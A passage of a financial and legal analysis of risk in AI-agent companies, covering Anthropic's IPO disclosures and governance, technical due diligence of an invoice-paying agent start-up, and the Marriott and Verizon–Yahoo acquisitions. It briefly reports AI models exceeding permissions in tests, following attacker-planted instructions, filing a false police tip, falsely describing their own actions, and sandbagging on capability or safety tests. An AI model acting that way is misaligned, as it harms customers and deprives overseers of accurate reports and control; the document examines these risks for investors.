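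Mills calls the paperwork "unusually candid", while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions fit, because Anthropic was candid about what its models had done in tests but much vaguer about what it expects them to do.

### What an analyst would still need

To turn the warnings into an expected loss, an analyst would first need the number of incidents and the number of tasks in which they could have happened. The figure "four models" gives neither the number of break-ins nor the number of tests. Four break-ins in 400 tests would be a rate of 1%, while four in 4 million would be one in a million. If customers gave the agents a million similar tasks a day, the first rate would imply 10,000 break-ins a day and the second only one.

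Incidents outside testing raise the same problem. According to ABC News, Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. An investor who reads about that case can't tell how many similar ones there have been.

Test results would help if they showed how often each model exceeded its permissions or obeyed instructions planted by an attacker. Developers publish some results in the "system cards" that accompany new models, but they mostly choose the tests themselves. An analyst would want the same test repeated on successive models to see whether the failure rate was falling.

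Insurance limits determine how much of a loss reaches shareholders. Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. An analyst needs to know the policies' limits and exclusions. If the policies paid at most $2 billion and an accident cost $10 billion, Anthropic would have to pay the other $8 billion. It probably could, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering, but a smaller agent company might go bankrupt.

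Spending on safeguards is the last gap. A single year's figure would prove little, because a company can spend a lot and still fail. A fall in safety spending while agent sales grew quickly would be a clearer warning. Amodei gave a partial figure a month after the filing, saying that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

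### Who can put safety before profit

Anthropic told investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A buyer of the shares therefore needs to know who decides how much testing to do.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. If the board held back a profitable model because it was unsafe, the duty to balance these interests would give the directors a strong defence against a shareholder lawsuit.

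The law permits that choice but does not require it. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If an Anthropic agent deleted the files of someone who owned no shares, that person could not sue the board under this law.

The voting arrangements matter more in practice. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes most of them, and the cover pages of the filing supply the rest:

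| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
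| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so most directors are chosen by people who gain nothing when the shares rise. The founders do gain, because each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but this would not weaken their control, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% until fewer than three founders remain.

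This structure protects the founders' judgement, not necessarily safety. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust's four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. An outside shareholder would be equally powerless whether they thought the company was taking too many risks or being too cautious.

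Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that its principles can lose it business. The company refused to accept a term allowing the US government to use its models for "any lawful purpose", which would have covered mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

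Investors might pay less for shares in a company that can make such choices without their consent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the public benefit duty could lead some of them to do so. PitchBook's (2026) scorecard for the company, made before the filing, gave governance a score of 8.0. PitchBook expected the score to be between 5.5 and 8.5 after the filing, so it could fall much further than it could rise.

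The stock returns of other companies do not support an automatic discount for founder control. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter on US technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But few of those companies had a legal duty to weigh profit against the public benefit.

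### What happened after the filing

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the 18 November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

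Part of the accusation matches what Anthropic told investors. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company expects to lose to rivals if this plan fails. The dropped commitment also shows anyone valuing the company that a developer can withdraw a voluntary control after investors have relied on it.

The sale went ahead despite the statement, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed. It sold 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Investors paid about $119.5 billion in total, including $26 billion in the private sale. The private buyers received Class N shares, which gave them no say over safety.

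On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. This brief slowdown came a month after Mowshowitz had read the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

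Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. At the $1.5 trillion offer valuation, that is a gain of about $105 billion. Postponing all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks would cut the company's value by about 1.1%, or $16 billion, if investors wanted a 10% yearly return. The actual loss from the delay should be smaller because existing models stay on sale, but it could be larger if a rival used the six weeks to win customers.

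The rise does not show that investors reward caution. Rumours had spread over the previous weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them and some experts thought them overblown, but they could have moved the shares in either direction. Investors may also have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be unusually powerful. The shares had traded for only six days, far too few to establish a normal return.

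Anthropic's share price was volatile. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that it rose from about $82, just below the offer price, to more than $110 in the week to 1 December. The higher price values the company at about $2 trillion. Anthropic was joining large-company share indexes that week, and funds that track those indexes had to buy its shares regardless of its safety.

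Published accounts mostly explain the valuation by factors other than safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) mentions strong demand for the shares, doubts about whether Anthropic can keep growing as competition increases, and worries about the cost of AI infrastructure. The comments from Axios and PitchBook come closest to linking the price to safety, but both concern governance and neither gives a dollar amount. Safety's effect on the price could even be positive, since Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract business customers.

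### The risks that fall on everyone else

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on AI.

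The obvious reply is that a prospectus exists to warn investors, and Chakravorti describes its original purpose that way. His examples also involve other organisations' systems, which a statement limited to harm from Anthropic's products would not cover.

Chakravorti's case is stronger where it rests on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware already requires such a corporation to report to its shareholders, at least every two years, on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He says Anthropic's disclosures on this describe effort rather than results. The shareholder report could include how many people Anthropic's agents had harmed and how many of them received compensation, without changing the purpose of a prospectus.

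He also argues that some public harms will eventually reach investors. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. If customers save money partly by not checking what their agents do, some of those savings will disappear when the errors surface, and customers may then spend less on agents. That would reduce Anthropic's revenue, so an investor has a reason to ask about overreliance even under the ordinary financial test.

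## Inspecting an agent company before buying it

Technical due diligence, the buyer's inspection of a company's software and security, can fill many of the gaps a prospectus leaves. It usually happens after the two sides agree on a rough price and before they sign a contract. The buyer wants to know whether any problem is bad enough to abandon the deal, and what the other problems will cost.

Suppose a buyer is considering paying $400 million for a start-up whose agent reads and pays invoices for 3,000 small businesses. Each business pays $5,000 a year for the service. The start-up rents its model from a larger developer.

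### The steps of an inspection

The inspectors first choose which systems to examine. At the invoice company they would concentrate on the agent, the store of customers' banking passwords and the software that releases payments, because a failure in any of these could cost millions. This saves time, but they can't assess a system nobody has told them about, and an old, forgotten server can give an intruder an easy way in.

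The buyer then requests documents, including security policies, network diagrams, earlier audits, certificates and supplier contracts. Gaps are informative, since a company with no written plan for handling an accident has probably never rehearsed its response. But policies only describe how a company intends to work. For example, a policy may require two people to approve every large payment while the software lets one person do it.

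The inspectors then run programs that scan the code for common mistakes, such as passwords written into it, and check the open-source packages the product depends on against public lists of known flaws. A scan can cover the whole product in hours, but it produces many false alarms and misses unpublished flaws and design mistakes. For example, it may miss that the software lets an agent approve its own payments, because no single line of code is unusual.

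In security testing, specialists try to break in as an attacker would. They can show how minor weaknesses combine into a serious one, which a scan seldom reveals. But they have only a few weeks and must stay within limits agreed with the seller, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail. Looking for an intruder who is already inside is a separate job, and a buyer that orders only a break-in test may never have it done.

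The buyer also asks for a list of past incidents and compares it with customer complaints, refunds and insurance claims. Sellers' lists were often incomplete before agents existed. Security Magazine's *Cybersecurity Programs Shown to Have Tangible Value in M&A Assessments* describes a 2019 survey of 250 US deal professionals by ISC2, an association of security specialists. Of those surveyed, 57% said an acquirer they worked with had been surprised by an unreported breach during an audit. A short list can also mean the company keeps poor records.

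Interviews help explain the findings from the other steps. An engineer can often say at once what they would fix if they had a free month, and why nobody has fixed it. But employees who will make money from the sale have a reason to play down problems, and no employee can describe an intrusion they haven't noticed.

Finally, the inspectors estimate how much each weakness will cost to repair, how long the repair will take and how much harm the weakness could do in the meantime. These estimates don't include weaknesses that the earlier steps missed.

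### What to ask about agents

These steps suit almost any software company. But an agent can cause harm even when its code works as its developers intended, so the buyer also has to find out what the agent is allowed to do and what it has done.

The buyer first needs a list of the agent's permissions, because these limit the damage it can do. The list should cover every account, tool and set of data the agent can use, and the actions that require human approval. Suppose the invoice agent can pay out up to $10,000 a day for each customer without approval. If one fault affected all 3,000 customers on the same day, the agent could send $30 million to the wrong people. The list can understate the danger, because permissions that look harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read a customer's email and request a new password may be able to get into accounts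 it was not meant to use.

Logs should record each action, the instruction that led to it and any human approval. Inspectors can pick some past tasks, reconstruct them from the logs and check the results against records the agent can't alter, such as bank statements. They need these outside records because a model may give a false account of its own actions, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reading logs at random is a poor way to find rare failures. If the agent makes an unauthorised payment once in 10,000 tasks, an inspector who reads 500 random logs has a 5% chance of seeing one. Searching for reversed payments, refused requests and customer complaints is likely to find more failures.

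The buyer should also ask how often the agent took unauthorised actions in tests, and how many tests there were. If an agent passes all of *n* independent tests, the data still allow, at the usual 95% confidence level, a failure rate of up to about

3 / n

An agent that takes no unauthorised actions in 3,000 tests could still have a true rate as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, an agent handling a million invoices a month would take about 1,000 unauthorised actions in that time.

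Even that limit holds only if the agent behaves the same way at work as it does in tests. In a 2026 client alert, the law firm Reed Smith warns buyers about "sandbagging", in which a developer or the AI system hides what the system can do or how safe it is. The firm advises buyers to ask for testing logs, safety incident reports, the results of simulated attacks and internal messages about the system's behavior. It also recommends that buyers get the right to run their own tests before the deal closes, under rules that protect the seller's trade secrets. One useful test is to replay past tasks in a copy of a customer's systems, because past tasks look more like ordinary work than invented ones do.

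A start-up that rents its model depends on the supplier's decisions. The buyer should check how much notice the supplier must give before changing or withdrawing the model, who pays if the model fails, and whether the supplier can end the contract when the start-up is sold. That last term is especially important if the buyer competes with the supplier. Inspectors can also run the agent on a rival model to see how much worse it performs. They usually can't examine how the supplier trained the model, and each new version makes earlier test results less reliable.

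Customer contracts determine how much of a loss the company must pay. If the invoice start-up's contracts limit each customer's claim to one year's fees, a $30 million accident would cost it at most $15 million in claims. If it has promised full compensation, it owes the whole $30 million. Salespeople sometimes agree to special terms to win large customers, so the buyer needs to read the signed contracts as well as the standard one. The calculations below assume the start-up has promised full compensation.

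### Putting a figure on security debt

Security debt consists of the known or discoverable security weaknesses that a company has not fixed and that a buyer inherits. The cost of repairing them is like the principal on a loan, and the extra risk until the repair is finished is like the interest.

Suppose the inspectors find that the invoice company's payment software accepts any payee the agent gives it. A separate check on payees would cost $1 million to build and take two years to introduce for every customer. With the check in place, the inspectors put the chance of a $30 million incident at 2% a year, which the buyer had already allowed for in its $400 million valuation. Until then, they put it at 8%. The adjustment is

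repair cost + (chance before repair − chance after repair) × loss × years
= $1 million + (8% − 2%) × $30 million × 2
= $1 million + $3.6 million
= $4.6 million

A buyer that subtracted only the repair bill would leave out more than three-quarters of the cost. The calculation assumes the risk stays at 8% until the last day. If the risk fell steadily as customers moved to the new system, the excess loss would halve to $1.8 million.

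The weakest number is the 8%. The inspectors know the cost of engineers and can work out the $30 million from the agent's permissions, but they have few past accidents from which to calculate a probability. If they can say only that the chance is somewhere between 3% and 20%, the adjustment could be less than $2 million or nearly $12 million:

| Yearly chance until repaired | Excess loss over two years | Adjustment | Share of the $400 million price |
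|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | 0.4% |
| 8% | $3.6 million | $4.6 million | 1.2% |
| 20% | $10.8 million | $11.8 million | 3.0% |

The range extends much further above 8% than below it. If every figure between 3% and 20% were equally likely, the average would be 11.5% and the adjustment $6.7 million. A buyer that used only the inspectors' best guess would then subtract about $2 million too little.

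Reducing the possible loss may be easier than estimating its probability. Suppose the start-up cut the agent's daily limit from $10,000 to $2,000 per customer until the repair was finished. The largest one-day loss would fall to $6 million, and the excess loss at 8% would fall from $3.6 million to $720,000. Even at 20%, it would be only about $2.2 million. Customers would have to approve larger payments themselves, and some might leave, but the buyer would have much less money at stake if its probability estimate were wrong.

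The inspectors also notice that the agent can delete accounting records at every customer, and in some cases the backups too. They estimate a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $200 million, half the price of the company. The expected loss is $2 million a year for as long as the agent keeps those permissions.

This danger is easy to see but hard to estimate, because nobody has counted accidents of this kind at similar companies. The inspectors can't show that 1% a year, which gives an expected annual loss of $2 million, is a better estimate than 0.1% or 3%, which would give $200,000 or $6 million. Adding the $2 million to the $4.6 million would make the total look more reliable than it is. The buyer should keep the two figures separate, because a lower price may be enough to deal with the $4.6 million, while the less certain risk may also call for escrow or insurance.

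### Marriott's purchase of Starwood

A start-up with several bidders may allow only two or three weeks for an inspection, and building a copy of a customer's systems for testing takes much of that time. But more time does not guarantee a better result. Marriott had ten months to inspect the Starwood hotel chain and still bought it with intruders in its network.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, described the intrusion in a 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*. According to the complaint, attackers broke into one of Starwood's public-facing web servers around 28 July 2014. They installed malicious software, stole administrators' passwords and used them to move around the network.

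On 16 November 2015, Marriott announced it would buy Starwood for $12.2 billion. Four days later, Starwood disclosed a different breach, in which malware had exposed customers' payment card details over 14 months. Starwood's investigators found inadequate firewalls, poor access controls, outdated software and a lack of multifactor login (a second proof of identity besides a password). Marriott therefore knew within a week of the announcement that Starwood's security was weak.

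Accounts of what Marriott did next differ. The FTC alleges that Marriott reviewed Starwood's security before the deal closed on 23 September 2016, including the failures behind the card breach. Shareholders who later sued Marriott's directors alleged that the board ranked cybersecurity as Marriott's top risk for 2016 but ordered no specific inspection of Starwood's (Will 2021, *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson*). An internal report noted that Starwood lacked certain protections for card data, but the board did not hear of this before the deal closed. Marriott hired the accounting firm PwC to assess Starwood's security only afterwards. Both accounts could be true, since Marriott's staff could have carried out a review without an order from the board.

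Mondaq's *Marriott International Inc fined £18.4m for personal data breach* reports that Marriott told the UK's data protection regulator it had been able to carry out only limited checks on Starwood's systems before buying the company. The regulator accepted that a company may be unable to inspect a competitor in depth before a takeover, but it expected checks to continue afterwards, according to Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020). A developer that wants to buy a rival agent company will face the same obstacle, because the seller won't want to reveal its code and test results to a competitor that may not complete the purchase. The two sides can hire outside specialists who see all of this material but give the buyer only their conclusions about risk.

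The intruders remained in the network for two years after the deal closed. On 7 September 2018, a security tool raised an alert about a search of Starwood's guest reservation database. Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) notes that such alerts covered only the tables containing payment card details, so searches of other personal data would not have triggered one. The intruders exported more guest data on 10 September. Marriott learned in early November that the intrusion dated from 2014 and disclosed the breach publicly on 30 November.

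By then the attackers had put malicious software on more than 480 systems at 58 locations. They had compromised 339 million guest records, including more than 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers.

A review of policies or a scan of the code would probably not have found the intruders in Starwood's network, because they were using real administrators' passwords. Marriott needed to look for unusual activity, but Starwood had kept few of the records required. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's summary of the shareholders' complaint in *In re Marriott International* (2021) cites a forensic report that Starwood did not monitor or log remote access. Anyone buying an agent company with poor logs has the same problem. A lack of evidence that its agents have exceeded their permissions means little, and the cost of proper logging belongs in the repair estimate.

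Certificates and outside assessments can also falsely reassure a buyer. Marriott relied on independent card-security assessors for advice about multifactor login on Starwood's systems. According to Stephenson Harwood, the UK regulator decided that this reliance did not break data protection law. Yet the FTC alleged that Starwood had failed to use multifactor login where its contracts and its own policies required it. Relying on an assessor can therefore protect a buyer from a penalty even if the systems remain open to intruders. At an agent company, a security certificate may cover how staff handle customer data but not what the agents do with it, so the buyer should check what the assessor examined and repeat the most important tests.

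Marriott also finished its repairs late. It had planned to move the data off Starwood's systems before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, but the work took until the end of the year. The UK penalty covered only failures between 25 May and 17 September 2018, so Marriott might have avoided much of it by finishing on time. In the $400 million example, a one-year delay in repairs would raise the excess loss from $3.6 million to $5.4 million.

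### What the missed intrusion cost

In July 2019 the UK regulator proposed fining Marriott £99.2 million. It found that Marriott had "failed to undertake sufficient due diligence" in the purchase, as quoted in ITPro's *Marriott fined £99m for 2018 data breach*. The final penalty, in October 2020, was £18.4 million. The regulator started from £28 million, took off a fifth for Marriott's response and other mitigating factors, and then about £4 million more because of the pandemic. It made no finding against the inspection, which had taken place before the GDPR applied.

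In October 2024, Marriott agreed to pay $52 million to settle with 50 US attorneys general. The settlement also requires it to assess the security of any company it buys and plan how to fix the weaknesses it finds (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Co-Leads $52 Million Multistate Settlement with Marriott*, 2024). The FTC separately ordered Marriott to set up a comprehensive security programme.

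Marriott International's *Financial Information* shows a $65 million charge in 2019 for the UK fine and a $39 million reversal in 2020, a net cost of $26 million. The $52 million settlement brings the total to $78 million, or about 0.6% of the $12.2 billion price. An inspector who predicted both penalties exactly would have given Marriott little reason to pay less. The same $78 million would have been almost a fifth of the price of the $400 million start-up.

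Besides the penalties, Marriott paid for lawyers, repairs and help for customers, and insurance covered some of this. Marriott International (2019) reported $28 million of breach expenses in the last quarter of 2018 and $25 million of insurance proceeds. Investors may have expected larger losses. According to the Delaware complaint, the shares fell by more than 5.5% after the announcement and by more than 12% over the following weeks. But neither figure is adjusted for the wider US market, which fell sharply that December.

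The courts have limited Marriott's bill so far. Will dismissed the shareholders' case in Delaware, ruling that they had sued too late over the inspection, and the Maryland court dismissed a similar federal case. In June 2025, an appeals court ruled that customers could not sue as a class, because members of Starwood's loyalty programme had given up that right in their contracts, as Bloomberg Law's *Marriott International Gets Data Breach Classes Decertified* (2025) reports. Marriott may therefore never have to pay for the harm to guests whose passport numbers leaked. The buyer of an agent company should look for similar waivers in the company's customer contracts, but outsiders harmed by an agent will usually have no contract with the company.

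Marriott's own network was also vulnerable, and buying a company with better security would not have prevented the breach there. The FTC alleged that other attackers used the passwords of employees at a franchised hotel to reach 5.2 million guest records between September 2018 and February 2020.

### Breaches around other acquisitions

Marriott is only one case, so it doesn't show how often acquisitions lead to breaches. *How Mergers and Acquisitions Increase Data Breaches* (Liang, Srinivas and Xue, 2025) examined 5,072 listed US companies from 2004 to 2021 and found that those making more acquisitions had more breaches. The increase was larger when the buyer and the target were in different businesses or were very different sizes, and when the deal attracted more publicity. *From Convergence to Compromise* (Srinivas, 2023) found that cross-border deals also increased the risk of breaches,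 especially when they were well publicised.

Surprisingly, they found that buying a more vulnerable company led to fewer breaches than buying a less vulnerable one. Buyers may inspect an obviously weak target more carefully and fix its problems sooner. If so, the more dangerous purchase may be a company whose security looks good enough that nobody checks it closely.

Companies that make many acquisitions may differ from others in ways that also attract hackers, such as growing quickly. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, reduced this problem by comparing merging hospitals with hospitals whose own mergers would close at least two years later, so the groups differed mainly in timing. Merging hospitals had about a 6% chance of a reported breach from a year before the deal closed to a year after, compared with about 3% in the other group.

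Hacking accounted for most of the increase. The chance of a hacking breach was 2.6% among the merging hospitals and 0.52% among those that merged later. Breaches caused by employees, such as lost records or improper access, did not rise significantly.

When Clement analyzed buyers and targets separately, the increase was statistically significant for buyers (3.3 percentage points) but not for targets (1.3 points). The estimate for targets is too imprecise to rule out a real increase. Still, a buyer that inspects only the target may overlook a larger risk in its own company.

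The higher risk of a breach also began before the two hospitals could have joined their computer systems. In the year before closing, the chance of a hacking breach was 1.41%, compared with 0.14% in the comparison group. In the year after, it was 1.19%, compared with 0.38%. Clement attributes this to hackers learning from merger news that a hospital has money and may be distracted. The inspection could also uncover old breaches, which would raise the number reported without any new attacks. Clement notes that ransomware, which is hard to hide, made up more than a third of the increase before closing, so better reporting could explain some of the rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

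Hospitals hold sensitive records and cannot easily shut down, so these figures may not apply to agent companies. A buyer can still test how a similar effect would change its estimate. If the purchase doubled the invoice company's risk from 8% to 16% in the first year, the excess loss would rise from $3.6 million to $6 million.

The buyer controls some of that risk. NYU's *Marriott's Settlement with the FTC* advises buyers not to connect an acquired company's systems to their own until they can do so safely. With an agent company, this advice also applies to granting the agent permissions. If the buyer lets the invoice agent pay the buyer's suppliers before the new check on payees is ready, it exposes its bank accounts to the weakness its inspectors found.

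## Writing the risk into the price and terms of a deal

The inspectors of the $400 million invoice start-up valued the flaw in its payment software at $4.6 million. They also estimated a 1% chance each year that the agent would delete customers' accounting records, which would cost $200 million, but they were much less sure about this risk. The buyer can respond by lowering its offer, asking for repairs, adding protection to the contract, buying insurance or dropping the deal.

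### The buyer's choices

A lower price suits a problem whose cost both sides can estimate. If the buyer pays $395.4 million instead of $400 million, it can repair the payment software itself and needs nothing more from the sellers. But the buyer can't ask for more money later if the repair costs three times the estimate.

The two sides also have to agree on the odds, which is much harder for the deletion risk. At a 1% yearly chance, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If that continues indefinitely, its present value is $20 million at a 10% required return. The present value falls to $2 million if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and rises to $60 million if it is 3%. Sellers who believe the chance is 0.1% won't accept a $60 million price cut.

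An indemnity, in which the sellers promise to pay for a named loss if it happens, avoids that argument. Sellers who are confident that the chance of the loss is 0.1% should expect the promise to cost them little, while a buyer who fears it is 3% would value the promise highly. The lawyers Crawford, Sun and Campbell expect sellers to resist cybersecurity indemnities except for specific known issues. The deletion permission is a known issue, so the buyer can reasonably ask for an indemnity.

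An indemnity protects the buyer only up to the amount the sellers can pay. By the time an accident happens, a start-up's founders may have spent their share of the price, and its venture funds may have passed theirs on to investors. Buyers therefore often ask for an escrow, in which a third party holds part of the price, commonly for 12 to 18 months, to pay the buyer's claims.

A buyer can reduce the risk itself by requiring the start-up to make two changes before closing. The start-up could lower the agent's daily payment limit to $2,000 per customer within days, which would reduce the price cut from $4.6 million to about $1.7 million. It could also remove the agent's permission to delete backups. The check on payees would take two years, which is too long to wait.

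Representations and warranties, the seller's contractual statements about the company, help with problems the inspectors missed. Foley Hoag's *M&AI* recommends statements that the company's AI complies with the law, that its data is accurate and secure, that it has the rights to its technology, and that it can keep its AI systems running after the sale. A buyer of an agent company should also ask for a statement about what the agents have done. The invoice start-up could state that, apart from any cases it lists, its agent has never made a payment without the approval the customer required.

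Sellers often want to add the words "to our knowledge", which would make them liable only for unauthorised payments they knew about. This limit matters more for agents than for most software because a model may conceal what it has done. Without those words, sellers pay if the statement is false, even if the agent misled them too.

The statement would still not cover an unauthorised payment made six months after the sale. Crawford and colleagues point out that warranties cover only breaches that happened before the deal, unless the contract also promises that adequate security was in place at closing. The buyer should therefore ask the sellers to state which controls on the agent were working on the closing date.

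Walking away makes sense when the deal would lose money at a level of risk the buyer can't rule out. Suppose the start-up is worth $30 million more to the buyer than the price it would pay, before counting the deletion risk. A 1.5% yearly chance of losing $200 million would cancel that gain, and the inspectors can't rule out a 3% chance. If the sellers will neither remove the permission nor give an indemnity, the buyer has good reason to leave. It can leave freely before signing, but afterwards it needs a reason that the contract recognises.

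### Verizon and Yahoo

On 23 July 2016, Verizon, the American phone company, agreed to buy Yahoo's internet business for about $4.83 billion. It learned of Yahoo's biggest security problems after signing. Two months later, Yahoo announced that intruders had stolen information about 500 million accounts in 2014.

The contract allowed Verizon to refuse to close if Yahoo's business had suffered a "material adverse effect", which broadly means serious harm to the business as a whole. Verizon could not be sure of winning on that ground, because Delaware's courts, which decide many large US merger disputes, had never released a buyer for that reason. They first did so in 2018, when they let the healthcare company Fresenius out of its agreement to buy the drug maker Akorn.

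Yahoo's *Schedule 14A* (2017), in which Yahoo asked shareholders to approve the sale, describes the bargaining in unusual detail. On 8 November 2016 the two sides reached a preliminary understanding to split certain liabilities from the 2014 theft evenly. In return, Verizon would give up possible claims, including any right to cancel because of the theft. Yahoo's account of this understanding mentions no price cut.

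Verizon put off a final decision in early December while Yahoo investigated files it had received from law enforcement. On 14 December Yahoo announced that a separate theft in August 2013 had affected more than a billion accounts. Its shares fell by more than 6%, according to Fortune (2016). With over 950 million shares trading at around $40, Yahoo lost more than $2 billion in market value, nearly half of what Verizon had agreed to pay for the business. Investors may have feared that the sale would collapse.

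On 1 February 2017 Verizon's chief executive, Lowell McAdam, offered Yahoo three options. Verizon could spend several more months assessing the damage and then decide whether to assert its legal rights, the two companies could cancel the deal, or Yahoo could accept a lower price. McAdam suggested a cut of up to $925 million could be appropriate. Yahoo's directors refused to go that high, and on 9 February the negotiators settled on a cut of $350 million, about 7% of the price.

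| Date | Accounts Yahoo had said were affected | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | None | $4.83 billion |
| November 2016 | 500 million | Even split of certain liabilities, with no price cut mentioned |
| 1 February 2017 | 500 million in 2014 and over 1 billion in 2013 | Verizon suggests a cut of up to $925 million |
| 20 February 2017 | The same | Cut of $350 million, plus a split of liabilities |
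| October 2017 | All 3 billion in 2013 | No further cut |

The final agreement also divided later costs. According to Verizon, Yahoo would pay half of any cash liabilities after closing from third-party lawsuits and from government investigations other than the SEC's, and all the costs of shareholder lawsuits and SEC investigations. The two sides agreed that the breaches would no longer count towards a material adverse effect, so Verizon could not use them to cancel the deal.

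Yahoo's promise to pay was credible because the company continued to exist after the sale. It changed its name to Altaba and kept its shares in the Chinese retailer Alibaba and in Yahoo Japan, which were worth more than $48 billion in February 2017. Few start-ups could offer comparable security. The promise also mattered to Verizon because most of Yahoo's representations expired at closing, so Verizon could not later claim that they had been false.

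### What the $350 million measured

In October 2017, about four months after the sale closed, investigators found that the 2013 theft had affected all 3 billion Yahoo accounts (DW, *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack*, 2017). Yahoo, Verizon, security firms and law enforcement had missed this despite months of work, according to a news report reposted by Fordham University (2017). The $350 million price cut therefore can't have been based on the full extent of the breach.

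The price cut was probably not a precise estimate of the known damage. The reduction Verizon sought fell from as much as $925 million to $350 million in eight days, and Yahoo's account includes no discovery in that time that would explain the change. Yahoo's directors said they accepted the cut partly because of the cost and length of a possible court fight, its effect on the business, and the time any alternative sale would take. They also acknowledged that the cost of the lawsuits and investigations was hard to estimate.

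The $350 million makes more sense as the price of settling a dispute. Suppose Yahoo's directors thought that going to court would cost $50 million and that they had a 25% chance of losing, in which case the next buyer would pay $1.2 billion less. Avoiding court would have been worth 25% of $1.2 billion plus $50 million, or $350 million, to Yahoo. These figures are invented, but they show how the price cut could depend as much on the strength of Verizon's legal position and Yahoo's other options as on the harm from the breach.

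The price cut also excluded much of the legal cost, because the two companies shared that separately. In 2020 a court approved a $117.5 million settlement with Yahoo's users. Under the agreed split, Verizon's half would have been about $59 million, roughly a sixth of the price cut. Altaba alone was responsible for the $35 million SEC penalty in 2018.

The split worked better than the price cut when the extent of the breach was unknown. If the extra 2 billion accounts led to larger claims, Yahoo's successor had to pay half of the increase, but the $350 million price cut stayed the same. The buyer of an agent company with poor logs is in a similar position, because it can't know how many unauthorised actions will be discovered later. It should be more willing to accept a small price cut if the sellers will share the cost of those actions.

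### Evidence from 607 deals

Verizon and Yahoo negotiated over a breach that had made headlines. *M&A and Cybersecurity Risk*, by Lattanzio and Taillard, examines whether ordinary cyber risk influenced 607 US deals between listed companies, announced from 2007 to 2018. It measures cyber risk with the score from Florackis and colleagues, which draws on annual reports. Lattanzio and Taillard classed companies with scores in the lowest third as low-risk, and repeated most tests with the lowest quarter and fifth.

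Low-risk companies were more likely to attract a bid, making up 38% of the targets but only 25% of similar companies that nobody had tried to buy. Some buyers may avoid riskier companies before negotiations start, which would not show up in a study of prices in actual deals. But the score measures what companies write, so a company can look low-risk because it writes little about risk.

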